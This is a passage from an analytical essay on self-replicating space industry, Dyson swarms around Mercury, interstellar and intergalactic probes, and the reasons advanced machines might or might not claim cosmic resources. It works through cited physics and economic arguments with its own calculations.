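Smith prefers Mars because it is easier to reach and to work on. By his figures, a spacecraft must change its speed by 12.58 kilometers a second to enter orbit around Mercury, but by only 2.83 for Mars. Mars's crust is also 14 per cent iron, compared with about 1 per cent for Mercury's. Sunlight is weaker at Mars, but Smith overstates the difference. He puts Mars 1.88 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, but 1.88 is the length of its year in Earth years. The correct figure is 1.52, which gives about 590 watts of sunlight per square meter instead of his 387. Easy access matters most while people are still sending machines and supplies from Earth. Once an industry could make everything itself, Mercury's stronger sunlight would matter more.

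*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes a factory that astronauts or remote operators would run and that would import its most complicated machines. Shubov expects about 50 doublings to lead to a civilization with 3 × 10^24 watts of electricity, under 1 per cent of the Sun's output, and 10^19 tonnes of structures and machinery. The human crew would have to grow along with the factory. He warns that designing just the part that shapes metal and assembles machines might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years, and that a fully autonomous factory might come only after people have settled the solar system.

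By his own figures, radiators of present design for the turbines he describes weigh 6 to 24 kilograms per kilowatt of useful power. At that rate, the radiators for 3 × 10^24 watts would weigh two to seven times as much as everything he expects the civilization to own. Even a swarm of this size would need lighter radiators, or solar cells thin enough to cool themselves.

### Orbits and ingredients

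To catch light leaving the Sun in every direction, collectors need orbits tilted at every angle, but material from Mercury starts in the plane of Mercury's orbit. Tilting an orbit there by 60 degrees requires a change in velocity of 48 kilometers a second, equal to the orbital speed. This takes about 1,150 megajoules per kilogram, nearly 130 times the energy needed to leave the planet. Doing it for all the collectors would take about six days of the Sun's output, much more than the lifting energy in the published budget. The finished swarm could supply that energy, but the requirement makes steeply tilted orbits unattractive early on.

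Mirrored collectors could also sail into place, because sunlight pushes on mirrors. At Mercury's distance, even a perfect mirror weighing 3.92 kilograms per square meter could change its velocity by at most half a kilometer per second each year. Tilting its orbit by 60 degrees would take at least a century, which is hard to reconcile with a five-year delay. At 90 grams per square meter, the same tilt could take as little as two or three years. Making collectors thin therefore speeds up transport as well as saving material.

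Because the crust contains little iron, the first collectors would have to be made mostly of other elements. According to Smith, it contains 29 per cent silicon, 10 per cent magnesium and 7 per cent aluminum, all of which would be useful. Shubov says that 1 to 3 per cent of the surface material is graphite. He also says that crude production of aluminum by electrolysis takes 80 megajoules a kilogram, about half the energy that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for processing each kilogram of collector. On that basis, making mirrors and struts seems feasible.

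Electronics and propellant would be harder to supply. If Mercury's rock contained as little copper as lunar soil does, each square meter of collector's share of the rock would yield less than a tenth of a gram of copper. Mercury has at least nine billion tonnes of ice near its poles, but spread over a full swarm, that is less than a millionth of a gram per square meter. Collectors would have to do without most scarce elements and steer without propellant. These limits would hardly affect a swarm of a few thousand square kilometers.

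### Keeping the collectors apart

A full swarm would contain 42 quadrillion (4.2 × 10^16) collectors of one square kilometer each. If one in 10,000 broke down, about the rate SpaceX reported for its satellites, four trillion would be drifting out of control.

Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, studied what would happen to a swarm that nobody maintained. Suppose its orbits were completely random. If P is the orbital period and F the share of the Sun's light that the swarm blocks, a collector can expect its first collision after roughly

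t = P/(2πF).

At the Earth's distance, a full swarm has P equal to one year and F equal to one, so the time is 0.16 years, or about two months. But in Lacki's simulations, a cascade of collisions destroys the swarm in about two days. Lacki assumes that the collectors are somewhat tougher than today's satellites, but they would still shatter at impact speeds of a few hundred meters a second, and objects on crossing orbits would meet at tens of kilometers a second. Each collision sprays out fragments, which knock larger pieces off other collectors, and some of those pieces are big enough to destroy a collector. *Dust to Dust* (2026), a study of what extinct civilizations might leave behind, also concludes that an abandoned full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

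Stronger materials would not solve the problem. Lacki estimates that no material held together by chemical bonds could survive impacts much above 11 kilometers a second.

Lacki's best arrangement replaces random orbits with circular belts, each slightly farther from the Sun and slightly more tilted than the last. Every belt needs its own distance because two circular orbits of the same size around the same star always cross. Collectors in neighboring belts move in nearly the same direction, so a stray one would hit its neighbors gently.

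This order doesn't last without maintenance. Jupiter's gravity would disrupt a swarm at the Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years. It can turn a circular orbit into a long, narrow one if the orbit is tilted by more than about 39 degrees relative to Jupiter's. Keeping the orbits below that angle would help, but would limit the swarm to at most 63 per cent of the Sun's light. Uneven heating also pushes collectors off course. Even harmless bumps between neighbors can gradually mix the belts until fast collisions begin, and Lacki suggests leaving wide gaps to stop collisions from spreading.

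Collectors might avoid collisions by steering, which they can do by reflecting sunlight. Lacki calculates that sunlight could change the speed of a very heavy collector, at a tonne per square meter, by 0.14 kilometers a second every thousand years. Undoing a typical disturbance would take a change of about 0.3 kilometers a second, but such disturbances need tens of thousands of years to develop, so there would be time to correct them. A collector weighing 3.92 kilograms per square meter could change speed about 250 times as quickly. Collectors might also catch each other with tethers as they pass and swing onto safer paths, while self-replicating repair machines recycled the wreckage.

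If a random swarm blocked only 1 per cent of the Sun's light, the collision time at the Earth's distance would rise to 16 years, but the cascade would still take only about eight months. Very light collectors could orbit more slowly because the pressure of sunlight would support part of their weight. But even if it supported half their weight, their speed would fall by only 30 per cent.

Lacki's results are a serious objection to the idea that swarms could last for millions of years after their builders have gone, but a weaker one to the forecast, which is about machines that are still there to maintain their collectors. For those machines, the results mainly imply that maintenance would never end and that a software fault or an attack could quickly destroy the whole swarm. Rivals sharing one swarm would have good reason to agree on traffic rules.

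### Sunlight on Earth

A full swarm at Mercury's distance would put the Earth in darkness. The Earth would still receive about as much power as it does now, because the swarm has to give off as heat whatever energy it absorbs. That power would arrive as infrared radiation, which plants can't use. Clouds and ice reflect about 30 per cent of sunlight today but would reflect much less of the infrared, so the Earth would probably heat up.

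Builders who wanted to spare the Earth could turn collectors edge-on whenever they passed between it and the Sun. Only about one part in 73,000 of the swarm's area would be edge-on at any moment, so the swarm would lose almost no power. But the Earth would then receive the swarm's waste heat as well as its normal sunlight. The extra heat would average about 340 watts per square meter over the whole planet, so the Earth would absorb more than twice as much energy as it does now and lose its oceans. The builders would therefore also have to direct the waste heat away from the Earth, perhaps by putting radiators on the sides of the collectors that face away from it.

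Moving the swarm farther out wouldn't necessarily help. Dyson's shell, at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, wouldn't block the Earth's sunlight, but if its inner side were as warm as its outer side, it would radiate the same 340 watts per square meter toward the Earth.

Even a small swarm could affect the climate. If a swarm caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light, never passed between the Earth and the Sun, and radiated heat equally in all directions, it would heat the Earth by about 3.4 watts per square meter, slightly less than doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would. A swarm that met only humanity's present power needs would have no noticeable heating effect.

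A collapsing swarm would be dangerous too. If half-millimeter collectors ground each other into grains a thousandth of a millimeter across, the dust could cover the Sun several hundred times over before sunlight blew the finest grains outward past the Earth. Lacki also points out that the surest way to protect a swarm from planets' gravity is to remove the planets, and that breaking up one like the Earth would take only the energy the Sun emits in a few days.

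## Expansion to other stars and galaxies

An industry that filled the solar system and kept doubling every year would need about 16,000 solar systems 14 years later. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, puts the number of stars within 100 light-years of the Earth at about 15,000. At that density, only about 40 lie within 14 light-years, the farthest anything could travel in that time. Yearly doubling therefore has to end soon after an industry fills its own solar system, however good its machines are.

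From then on, the industry can grow only as fast as its frontier moves. If the frontier moves outward at speed v through a region with n stars per unit of volume, the number of stars it has reached after time t is

N = (4/3)π × n × (vt)³.

Doubling N means multiplying t by the cube root of 2, or 1.26, so each doubling takes about a quarter as long as the expansion has already lasted. After a century, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. Better machines could get more use out of each star's light, but that adds only a limited number of doublings.

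The galaxy's shape slows growth further. Barlow treats it as a disc 1,000 light-years thick. A frontier moving at 1 per cent of light speed crosses that thickness in 100,000 years. After that, it can spread only along the disc, so the number of stars reached grows with the square of time.

### What a probe has to do

A von Neumann probe has to get through five steps at each star, and people have done something comparable for only one of them.

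| Step | What the probe needs | Nearest achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | At least 1% of light speed | Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at 0.006% |
| Cruise | Centuries of travel without outside repair | Voyager 1 worked for more than 45 years |
| Braking | A way to lose all that speed at the target | None |
| Landing | Finding and reaching a suitable asteroid by itself | Spacecraft have touched down on asteroids, with people planning the approach |
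| Replication | Building a copy of itself from local rock | None |

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, writes that craft designed to reach a fifth of light speed are already in development. He cites Breakthrough Starshot, a sail that would carry a few grams past a star and could not stop there.

Barlow expects the probe to carry only robots, a slow assembler and some starting supplies. The robots would explore the new system and gather material, and the assembler would refine it into parts for a large factory, which would build the next probes. Barlow bases this on a probe design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980. The probe in that design would weigh about ten million tonnes with its fuel. Barlow allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the launch of its successors.

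As in Hanson's model of colonists, the frontier's average speed is the length of a hop divided by the journey time plus the delay. With hops of 100 light-years at 1 per cent of light speed, each journey takes 10,000 years, so a 1,000-year delay has little effect. The frontier moves at ten-elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about ten million years. At half the speed of light, the journey takes only 200 years, and the delay at the factories makes up most of the time per hop. Making the probes 50 times as fast therefore makes the frontier only about nine times as fast.

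The probe's computer is another uncertainty. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated that a spacecraft with roughly the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s. They argue that a system trained only on conditions in our solar system would perform badly in a very different star system. They also say radiation damage to the computer is a neglected problem. Barlow thinks the machines would need great skill at narrow tasks, such as judging what an asteroid is made of, but not a human level of initiative. He adds that it might be wise to limit their intelligence. In 2012 he expected suitable AI to take up to a few hundred years, but it now looks closer than the propulsion.

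Copying errors are a common worry about such probes. Barlow's scheme takes about 1,000 generations to cover the galaxy and builds roughly one factory per star, or 4 × 10^11 factories. The cells of a human body divide about 10^16 times in a lifetime, mostly without disaster, so the number of copies alone is no reason to expect failure. Barlow also proposes that the nearest colonies ask Earth every century whether to continue. If 1,000 years passed without approval, they would tell the rest to stop building, though this safeguard works only if every colony obeys.

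### Launching at every galaxy in reach

Armstrong and Sandberg avoid most of these generations by sending probes directly to their destinations. A coasting probe needs more time to reach a distant galaxy than a near one, but very little more energy. The Mercury swarm would launch probes at every reachable galaxy, and each probe that arrived would build its own swarm and launch probes at the stars around it. Probes would then reach nearly every star in two or three generations.

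"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the replicator, the part of the probe that has to reach the destination, weighs 30 grams. It supports this figure with the example of an acorn, which can weigh a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Its upper bound is 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in Freitas's design.

Launchers in space supply the speed, so the probe carries fuel only for braking. A rocket that must lose speed v needs a starting mass m₀ for a final mass m₁ given by

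v = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁)),

where u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of the speed of light, c. For their fission rocket u is about 0.04. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a million times the final mass, or about 31 tonnes for 30 grams. Stopping from 80 per cent would take a trillion times, or 32 million tonnes, which is why each kind of rocket gets its own speed. The last two columns give the time a complete swarm would need to power all the launches.

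| Braking | Launch speed | Probe mass for 30 g | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy, 30 g | Launch energy, 500 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% of c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% of c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% of c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

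The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of space to slow them relative to the galaxies around them. This helps only on the longest journeys.

The launch takes hours because the Sun is so powerful. One fusion probe carries 9 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, about a year and a half of humanity's energy supply. If collectors are one-third efficient, as in the Mercury calculation, and launchers waste half the energy they receive, each probe uses six times that much sunlight. The Sun emits this amount in 14 millionths of a second. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take six hours of the Sun's full output, or 25 days for a swarm that caught 1 per cent of the light.

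Those six hours account only for the energy, and launching the probes would take much longer. At 100,000 times the Earth's gravity, a probe needs about seven minutes and 61 million kilometers to reach 80 per cent of light speed, slightly more than Mercury's distance from the Sun. Sending them all in six hours would mean nearly 30 million launches in progress at once. With 1,000 launchers, it would take about 20 years, which is still very short compared with the journeys.

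The payload's mass matters more. If it were 100 tonnes, which is within Hein and Baxter's range for a brain-sized computer, the fusion launches would use as much energy as the Sun emits in about 2,300 years. A civilization could supply that energy over a million years, but the launches would no longer be a minor project.

Some of the fuel would also decay on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate the fusion rocket's performance with tritium, which has a half-life of 12 years. Helium-3 would be an easy replacement because it is stable and releases about as much energy. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a probe crossing a billion light-years at half the speed of light would arrive with less than a fifth of its original supply. The fission probe therefore looks unsuitable for most of the 116 million galaxies unless it carries a longer-lived material, such as thorium, and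 turns it into fuel on arrival.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. They assume that a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a hand grenade. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram carries that much. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = exp(d × A × ρ),

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies R is about 31, so they send 40. Ten times as much dust would raise R to about 7 × 10^14. They warn that it would make leaving our own small group of galaxies problematic, but their formula is kinder than that, since 40 probes would still be enough for galaxies a tenth as far away. Dust inside the Milky Way is much denser, and they suggest that the probes may have to start from staging points outside it.

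### The receding galaxies

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models civilizations as spheres that expand at a fixed fraction of light speed. In the main example, the frontier moves at half the speed of light, and machines put matter to use 100 million years after the frontier passes it. A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its expansion speed, so a type of civilization that expands a tenth as fast must arise 1,000 times as often to hold the same share of the universe. A few fast-expanding civilizations could therefore end up holding nearly all of the universe.

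The fixed speed is an assumption. Olson justified it in 2015 by arguing that probes could gather fuel and copy themselves on the way, and later by arguing that they could make short hops from galaxy to galaxy. The model doesn't show that any civilization would expand. A later version, in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), treats the fraction of civilizations that expand as an unknown.

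Even at a fixed speed, the expansion ends. Space itself is stretching at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies away faster than anything can follow. Cosmologists keep track of this with a map that stretches along with space, so that a galaxy stays at its present distance on the map. If a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today, a traveller at speed v covers v/a(t) of map distance in each unit of time. Adding this up over the whole future gives a finite limit even for light:

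R(max) = c × ∫ dt/a(t) ≈ 16.6 billion light-years.

A frontier moving at half the speed of light can eventually reach 8.3 billion light-years on this map. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probes reach only about 4 billion light-years, because they coast and lose speed as space expands. Launching new probes from each galaxy restores the speed. If the stops are short, this would bring more than eight times as many galaxies within reach, so the direct route is a poor choice for slower probes.

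The universe's accelerating expansion is only a weak reason to move early, though Olson cites it. The reachable distance shrinks by one light-year a year, so the reachable volume falls by about two parts in ten billion annually. At Armstrong and Sandberg's estimated density of bright galaxies, roughly one of the seven billion within reach is lost each year. Waiting a million years to design better probes would put about 0.02 per cent of them out of reach.

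The limit matters more for anyone who wants something back. A colony can signal home only if enough of the distance limit is left after the outward journey. If the colony and its home are to send n messages in turn, the colony can be no farther away than

R(n) = v × R(max)/(1 + n × v/c).

If the civilization expands at 26 per cent of light speed, half of its final volume will be too far away to send even one message home. The share rises to 70 per cent at half the speed of light and to seven-eighths close to light speed. Olson applies this to Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet and gathers distant resources to serve it. Resources beyond the range of a message home are worth nothing to this agent, so it would presumably stop at that distance or sooner. Expansion could still continue if the colonists of each galaxy had their own reasons to settle the next one, even if their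 goals changed from one generation to the next.

### Paying now for a gain centuries later

A machine that discounts the future counts a later gain for less than the same gain now. Bostrom argues in a footnote that this would not bring expansion to a halt, even though the speed of light prevents holdings from growing exponentially. Suppose a probe launched t years from now costs C and brings a gain worth G after a further delay of L years. At a yearly discount rate r, its value today is

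(G/(1 + r)^L − C)/(1 + r)^t.

Bostrom is right that discounting for the launch date, t, can't turn a worthwhile launch into a bad one, because it reduces the cost and the gain by the same factor. But the delay between launch and payoff, L, reduces only the gain. He addresses this by saying that the two discounts are the same up to a constant factor, though for interstellar travel that factor can be enormous.

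| Delay between paying and receiving | Share of value kept at 5% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 78% | 99.5% |
| 100 years | 0.8% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 6 × 10^-22 | 37% |
| 100,000 years | Effectively nothing | 4 × 10^-44 |

A 5 per cent annual discount rate makes little difference to an asteroid mine that yields a return after five years. A star can still be a good investment at that rate because its output is so large. The fusion probe uses 5.4 × 10^21 joules of sunlight. At 5 per cent, a permanent supply of a star's whole output is worth about 20 years of that output, or 2.4 × 10^35 joules, on the day it starts. That is more than 40 trillion times the energy the probe uses, enough to make up for a delay of about 640 years. With the 500-tonne replicator, the delay it can make up for falls to about 300 years, which is still enough time to reach many nearby stars at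 80 per cent of light speed and build a swarm there.

Barlow's slow probes fail the same test, since they need more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star and then a very long time to build a factory. Trips to any other large galaxy fail it by far more because they take millions of years, so only an agent that barely discounts the future would launch one.

The calculation leaves out the resources needed to invent the probe. It also counts energy at the other star as if it were energy at home, although nobody could ship most of it back.

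### Would distant computing be worth having?

In a 2005 mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Dan Clemmensen considered a superintelligence that wants distant computers only for the knowledge they send home. He supposed that it could use an asteroid's worth of computing material for a colony four light-years away. Even a probe travelling at light speed would take four years to arrive, with knowledge that was by then four years old, and the first results would come back at least eight years after launch. Clemmensen thought the superintelligence might learn more by adding the asteroid to itself, in which case it would never leave its own star.

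Hanson replied that the prediction depends on the assumed goal. A civilization that wanted to colonize as far and as fast as possible would behave very differently.

Clemmensen's example is also less discouraging than it looks. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, an eight-year wait reduces the value by about a third, so the colony would only have to provide about 1.5 times what the asteroid would have provided at home. A colony that could copy itself would have a whole star system to use. The example applies best when the work can't be divided between distant computers, or when the machine discounts the future very heavily.

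Clemmensen had suggested a source of such impatience in 1996, in a thread called *Darwinian Extropy*. A superintelligence would think so fast that any return from another star would lie an enormous number of computing steps in the future. Suppose a machine thinks a million times as fast as a person and discounts future returns by 5 per cent for each year it experiences. It would place less than 1 per cent of full value on any return more than an hour in the future. That rules out investing in other stars, asteroid mines and nearly every factory, so such a machine would not have developed its own solar system either.

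Hanson answered at the time that selection acts on discount rates too. Once growth within a solar system stops, the parts of its population with longer time horizons come to dominate, until leaving looks attractive. Clemmensen pointed out that this assumes many separate agents, whereas a single superintelligence might control the whole system. Bostrom objected instead that expansion would use a tiny share of the superintelligence's resources, while the gains could last for billions of years. It would refuse, he argued, only if giving up a little material greatly reduced its computing power and acquiring more added almost none. Clemmensen replied that he had meant the discount rate only as an example of why superintelligences might stay at home, and that he considered their real motives incomprehensible to people.

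The timing also depends on what the material could produce at home. While local industry doubles every year, an asteroid's worth of machines would grow into 256 asteroids' worth during Clemmensen's eight years. An agent that cared only about the return would therefore tend to wait until local growth slowed, as the colonists in Hanson's model do.

### Two separate forecasts

Developing the solar system and settling the galaxy should have separate probabilities. Developing the solar system requires self-replicating industry and returns the resources invested in it within years. Settling the galaxy also requires machines that can survive centuries of travel and brake from a large fraction of light speed, and an owner who cares about results too distant to benefit its home system. Someone could consistently think a Dyson swarm around the Sun is likely and one around another star is unlikely.

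Expanding within the solar system would make it easier to reach other stars. A swarm of solar collectors that caught only a millionth of the Sun's light could gather enough energy for a fusion probe every 14 seconds. But this would not provide the missing motive to go, and an agent with a deadline or a high discount rate could stop at the edge of the solar system even with plenty of power to spare.

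Probes could also spread to every star in a galaxy without developing much of it, leaving almost all of the starlight idle. Barlow's explorers would use at most a handful of minor planets and comets in each system, because their purpose is to send back information. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization with no use for distant galaxies might still fill them with "police probes" to stop rivals or its own dissidents from settling there first.

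## Reasons an advanced machine might leave resources unused

An advanced machine could leave a star's light and planets unused because it was saving them for later or because it never wanted them, and the two cases would look alike from a distance. But a machine that is saving a planet has a reason to get there first and keep others away, so a reason to delay using resources can also be a reason to expand early. Machines would stay at home only if they had reasons never to claim the resources.

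### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in detail for delay in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They suggest that a patient civilization would gather resources, shut down nearly everything, and wait for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, after the sleep of some animals through hot summers, and they proposed it to explain why nobody has seen aliens.

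The argument starts from the Landauer limit, which makes erasing a bit cheaper at lower temperatures. The sky is now at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The accelerating expansion of space cools that radiation exponentially. If a machine has energy E and waits for a time t, the number of bits it can erase is at most

N = E/(kT₀ ln 2) × e^(Ht),

where T₀ is the sky's present temperature and H is the rate at which space expands. At the present rate, the temperature halves about every 10 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues expect the cooling to end in about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, because the accelerating expansion produces a very faint radiation of its own. A joule would then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. By their calculation, the mass of the Earth, turned into energy at that time, could power more computing than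 the whole observable universe could today.

The 10^30-fold gain from waiting for the universe to cool is an upper limit. Computing warms the computer, so a civilization at the final temperature would have to work extremely slowly. Even one as large as a supercluster of galaxies would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues think 10^-8 kelvin is more realistic, which means waiting 270 billion years for a gain of about 270 million times. A civilization that used up a supercluster's ordinary matter within 10^33 years, in case protons decay, would be kept at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin by its own heat, limiting the gain to about 360,000 times.

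These rewards are still large, but they build up very slowly. While the sky cools, a joule gains about seven billionths of one per cent in value each year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the machine's discount rate and its yearly risk of losing the store add up to less than that. Even with no discounting, the machine would need a better than even chance of keeping its store through each 10 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the Earth.

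Sandberg and colleagues respond to the point about discounting by noting that a sleeping machine experiences no delay. This answer works for an agent that discounts only the time it experiences, but others could still steal its resources while it sleeps. They therefore expect the civilization to leave automatic guards, which would keep its own members from using resources early and might forbid younger civilizations from launching self-replicating probes.

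Waiting also makes sense only if the machine wants as much computing as possible, or something that computing produces, and does not care when it gets it. A machine that works for people alive today would gain nothing by waiting. A contributor to the online discussion *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy* adds that a machine might need its results early, for example to influence how the universe ends.

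### Using matter now without losing the later gain

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a machine doesn't have to put its entropy into the sky. It can put it into any matter that has room for more. They measure that room as negentropy, the difference between the entropy S that a system has and the most it could have with the same energy, S(max). One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data at any temperature, so the number of bits a machine can erase is

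N = (S(max) − S)/(k ln 2).

For example, suppose a machine has two rocks of about a kilogram each, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 200. Heat flowing between them can run an engine, which powers a device that erases bits and moves their entropy into the colder rock. By the time both rocks reach 300 kelvin, the device can have erased about 1.2 × 10^25 bits. This number doesn't depend on the sky's temperature. All the original energy is still in the rocks, so the machine can insulate them and later use the temperature difference between them and a colder sky.

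Bennett and colleagues see no reason yet to wait for the sky to cool, because the universe is full of matter at different temperatures. They think a reason would arise only after a civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to a single temperature. Even then, it could build a large empty container and, once the sky was colder than this matter, use sky radiation trapped inside as a cold store. Since each container takes matter to build, the cooling of the sky gives a civilization an extra reason to claim as much matter as possible, including inert material that has no other use.

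This reply is weakest on insulation. A reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias objected that some heat always leaks out, so part of the later gain is lost for good. Bennett and colleagues say they did not address the limits of insulation or effects such as the finite size of atoms. A typical Dyson swarm would lose the later gain entirely, because it radiates all its waste heat into a sky that is still warm. But leaks would also drain whatever a sleeping civilization had stored.

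Another reader of the blog suggested using a very large black hole as a heat sink, an idea Sandberg and colleagues also mention in a footnote. The black hole at the center of our galaxy has a temperature of about 1.5 × 10^-14 kelvin, far colder than the sky. In principle, a machine near it could get much of the benefit of a colder universe now, though getting the full benefit would be extremely slow.

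Sunlight is a special case because leaving it alone does not save it for later. About 86 per cent of a lump of the common isotope of uranium will still be there in a billion years, but light that leaves the Sun today is gone. One reader of the blog compared the universe to a car with a leaking gas tank. Sandberg and colleagues reply that the leak is small, since a star like the Sun radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass in its lifetime. Whether that is negligible depends on the machines' technology. If they can turn any matter entirely into energy, they lose very little by ignoring the light, but if they can only fuse hydrogen into helium, they lose about 14 per cent of all the energy they could ever get from the Sun.

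An aestivating civilization, which stays dormant until the universe is cooler, might leave the Sun's light unused for billions of years while keeping control of the Sun. Supporters and critics of this idea disagree about when to use resources, but both expect a civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible to claim them early.

### Small, fast minds

In a 2018 newspaper column quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), the physicist Frank Wilczek suggested that advanced minds wanting to be both quick and coherent would keep their technology small. Light travels only three centimeters in the time a computer running at 10 billion steps a second takes to complete one step, so parts that need up-to-date information from each other can't be much farther apart than that.

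The three-centimeter limit applies only to parts that exchange results at every step. Parts that exchange results every thousand steps can be 30 meters apart, and those that do so every million steps can be 30 kilometers apart. Current AI systems spread a single job over thousands of processors in a large building. By this argument, a fast mind still has some natural size beyond which more hardware adds little to its speed.

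Heat also limits how much energy such a mind can use. At 300 kelvin, a sphere one kilometer in radius can radiate less than six billion watts from its surface. The Sun's output could run about 66 quadrillion such spheres, so a machine that wanted a single fast mind would need only a tiny fraction of it. The machine could collect enough sunlight near the Earth or use a reactor instead.

One reader of Centauri Dreams replied that a machine's brain should be compact but its body needn't be. Pipes could carry heat out to larger radiators, and distant collectors could beam power in. Records that the mind rarely uses could be stored light-hours away. A mind that fits inside a building is also easy to destroy, so it would want defenses and backup copies elsewhere. Copies on a few hundred asteroids would be enough for most of these purposes, and none of them requires a Dyson swarm.

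Signal delay is therefore a good reason to keep each mind small, but no reason to have only one. A machine that wanted many separate minds could still fill the solar system with them.

### Smaller scales and colder places

In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2011), the futurist John Smart expects nearly every sufficiently advanced civilization to move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient machinery, and to end in something like a black hole. He compares this to the growth of an embryo, which follows a fixed plan even though much of evolution is unpredictable.

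Smart's evidence is that the most complex things have appeared in smaller and smaller places. The earliest structures spanned whole regions of the universe. Later ones occupied galaxies, then planets, then the surface of one planet, then cities. The next may soon occupy computers within those cities. Smart accepts that systems also spread outward for a time, and he expects intelligent robots to colonize the solar system. He thinks such expansions stop when they reach a local limit or produce the next level of complexity. He concedes that the hypothesis may not be provable with today's science.

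The trend covers only the most complex system at each stage and leaves out what supports it. Cities cover a few per cent of the land at most, but farming takes up more than a third of it. As computers have shrunk, people have built more mines, factories and power stations to make and run them. Gathering matter would be useful even at Smart's final destination, a black hole, because the amount of information a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass.

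The philosopher Clément Vidal gives a related reason for machines to turn to smaller scales, which Centauri Dreams has also described. Measured in powers of ten, there is more room below the human scale than above it. The observable universe is about 10^27 times as wide as a person is tall, while the smallest length that physicists think is meaningful is about 10^35 times smaller than a person. But nobody knows how to build anything from parts smaller than atoms, which are only about 10^10 times smaller than a person.

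Miniaturization could still postpone expansion. A machine can double its computing by doubling either its energy supply or the number of operations it gets from each joule. An H100 processor uses about 240 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, for each operation. If every operation has to erase a bit, efficiency can double at most 28 more times. At one doubling every two years, the machine could keep increasing its computing for up to 56 years without more sunlight. After that it would need more energy, and each additional joule would provide far more computing than before. Reversible computing might allow further efficiency gains, but it would also give the machine a use for more matter.

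In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury predict that advanced civilizations will move to colder places. They assume that these civilizations want to process information as efficiently as possible, which is easier in the cold. Starlight keeps objects in the inner galaxy warm, so they expect the civilizations to drift toward the rim, stopping where matter becomes too scarce. The travelers would be compact and in no hurry, so they would need little energy except to speed up and slow down.

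By their own figures, the gain from moving outward is small. They estimate that at the Sun's distance from the center of the galaxy, starlight has slightly less than twice the energy density of the background radiation. A large black object there, far from any star, would settle at about 3.5 kelvin, compared with 2.7 kelvin outside the galaxy, so moving all the way out would improve efficiency by less than 30 per cent. The computer's own waste heat would matter much more, and a civilization can deal with that by building larger radiators anywhere it has enough material.

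Ćirković and Bradbury describe their civilizations as city-states rather than empires. They note that city-states have been more common than empires in human history, and they doubt that policing the galaxy could ever be worth the resources it would take. Ćirković develops the contrast in *Against the Empire* (2008), where an advanced civilization sets some of the limits on its own growth. The comparison also supports the case for expansion, since Athens imported much of its grain from around the Black Sea and Venice held ports across the eastern Mediterranean. A compact civilization might also want supplies from distant places, even uninhabited ones.

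### How much energy is enough

An advanced civilization's demand for energy may stop growing, though many arguments for expansion assume it won't. Centauri Dreams describes a 2024 paper on whether astronomers could detect solar panels on other planets, in which Ravi Kopparapu of NASA and his colleagues found that 30 billion people with a high standard of living would need much less energy than their planet receives from its star. Kopparapu infers that civilizations may spread within their own systems, or to nearby stars, without feeling compelled to fill the galaxy.

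Simple arithmetic supports the main finding. At 10 kilowatts each, slightly more than the average American uses, 30 billion people would need 3 × 10^14 watts. That is about 16 times what humanity uses now but only 0.2 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth. An industry that doubled every year would reach that level in four years.

The result depends on two limits on people that may not apply to machines. Human populations grow slowly, and many are about to shrink. Each person can also use only so much heating, food and travel. A company can copy a machine mind as soon as the copy earns more than it costs to run, with no biological limit on the number of copies. One reader of Centauri Dreams noted that AI can push up energy demand even when the population is stable. If each of the 30 billion people employed 1,000 machine minds that used a kilowatt each, the total would be 3 × 10^16 watts,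 or about 18 per cent of the Earth's sunlight. That is well above the 5 per cent at which Davidson and Hadshar expect industry to start looking to space.

The finding would also apply to machines if they worked only for people and people eventually had enough, or if a law capped the number of machines. In both cases the limit comes from people. We could infer little from it about machines that pursued open-ended goals of their own.

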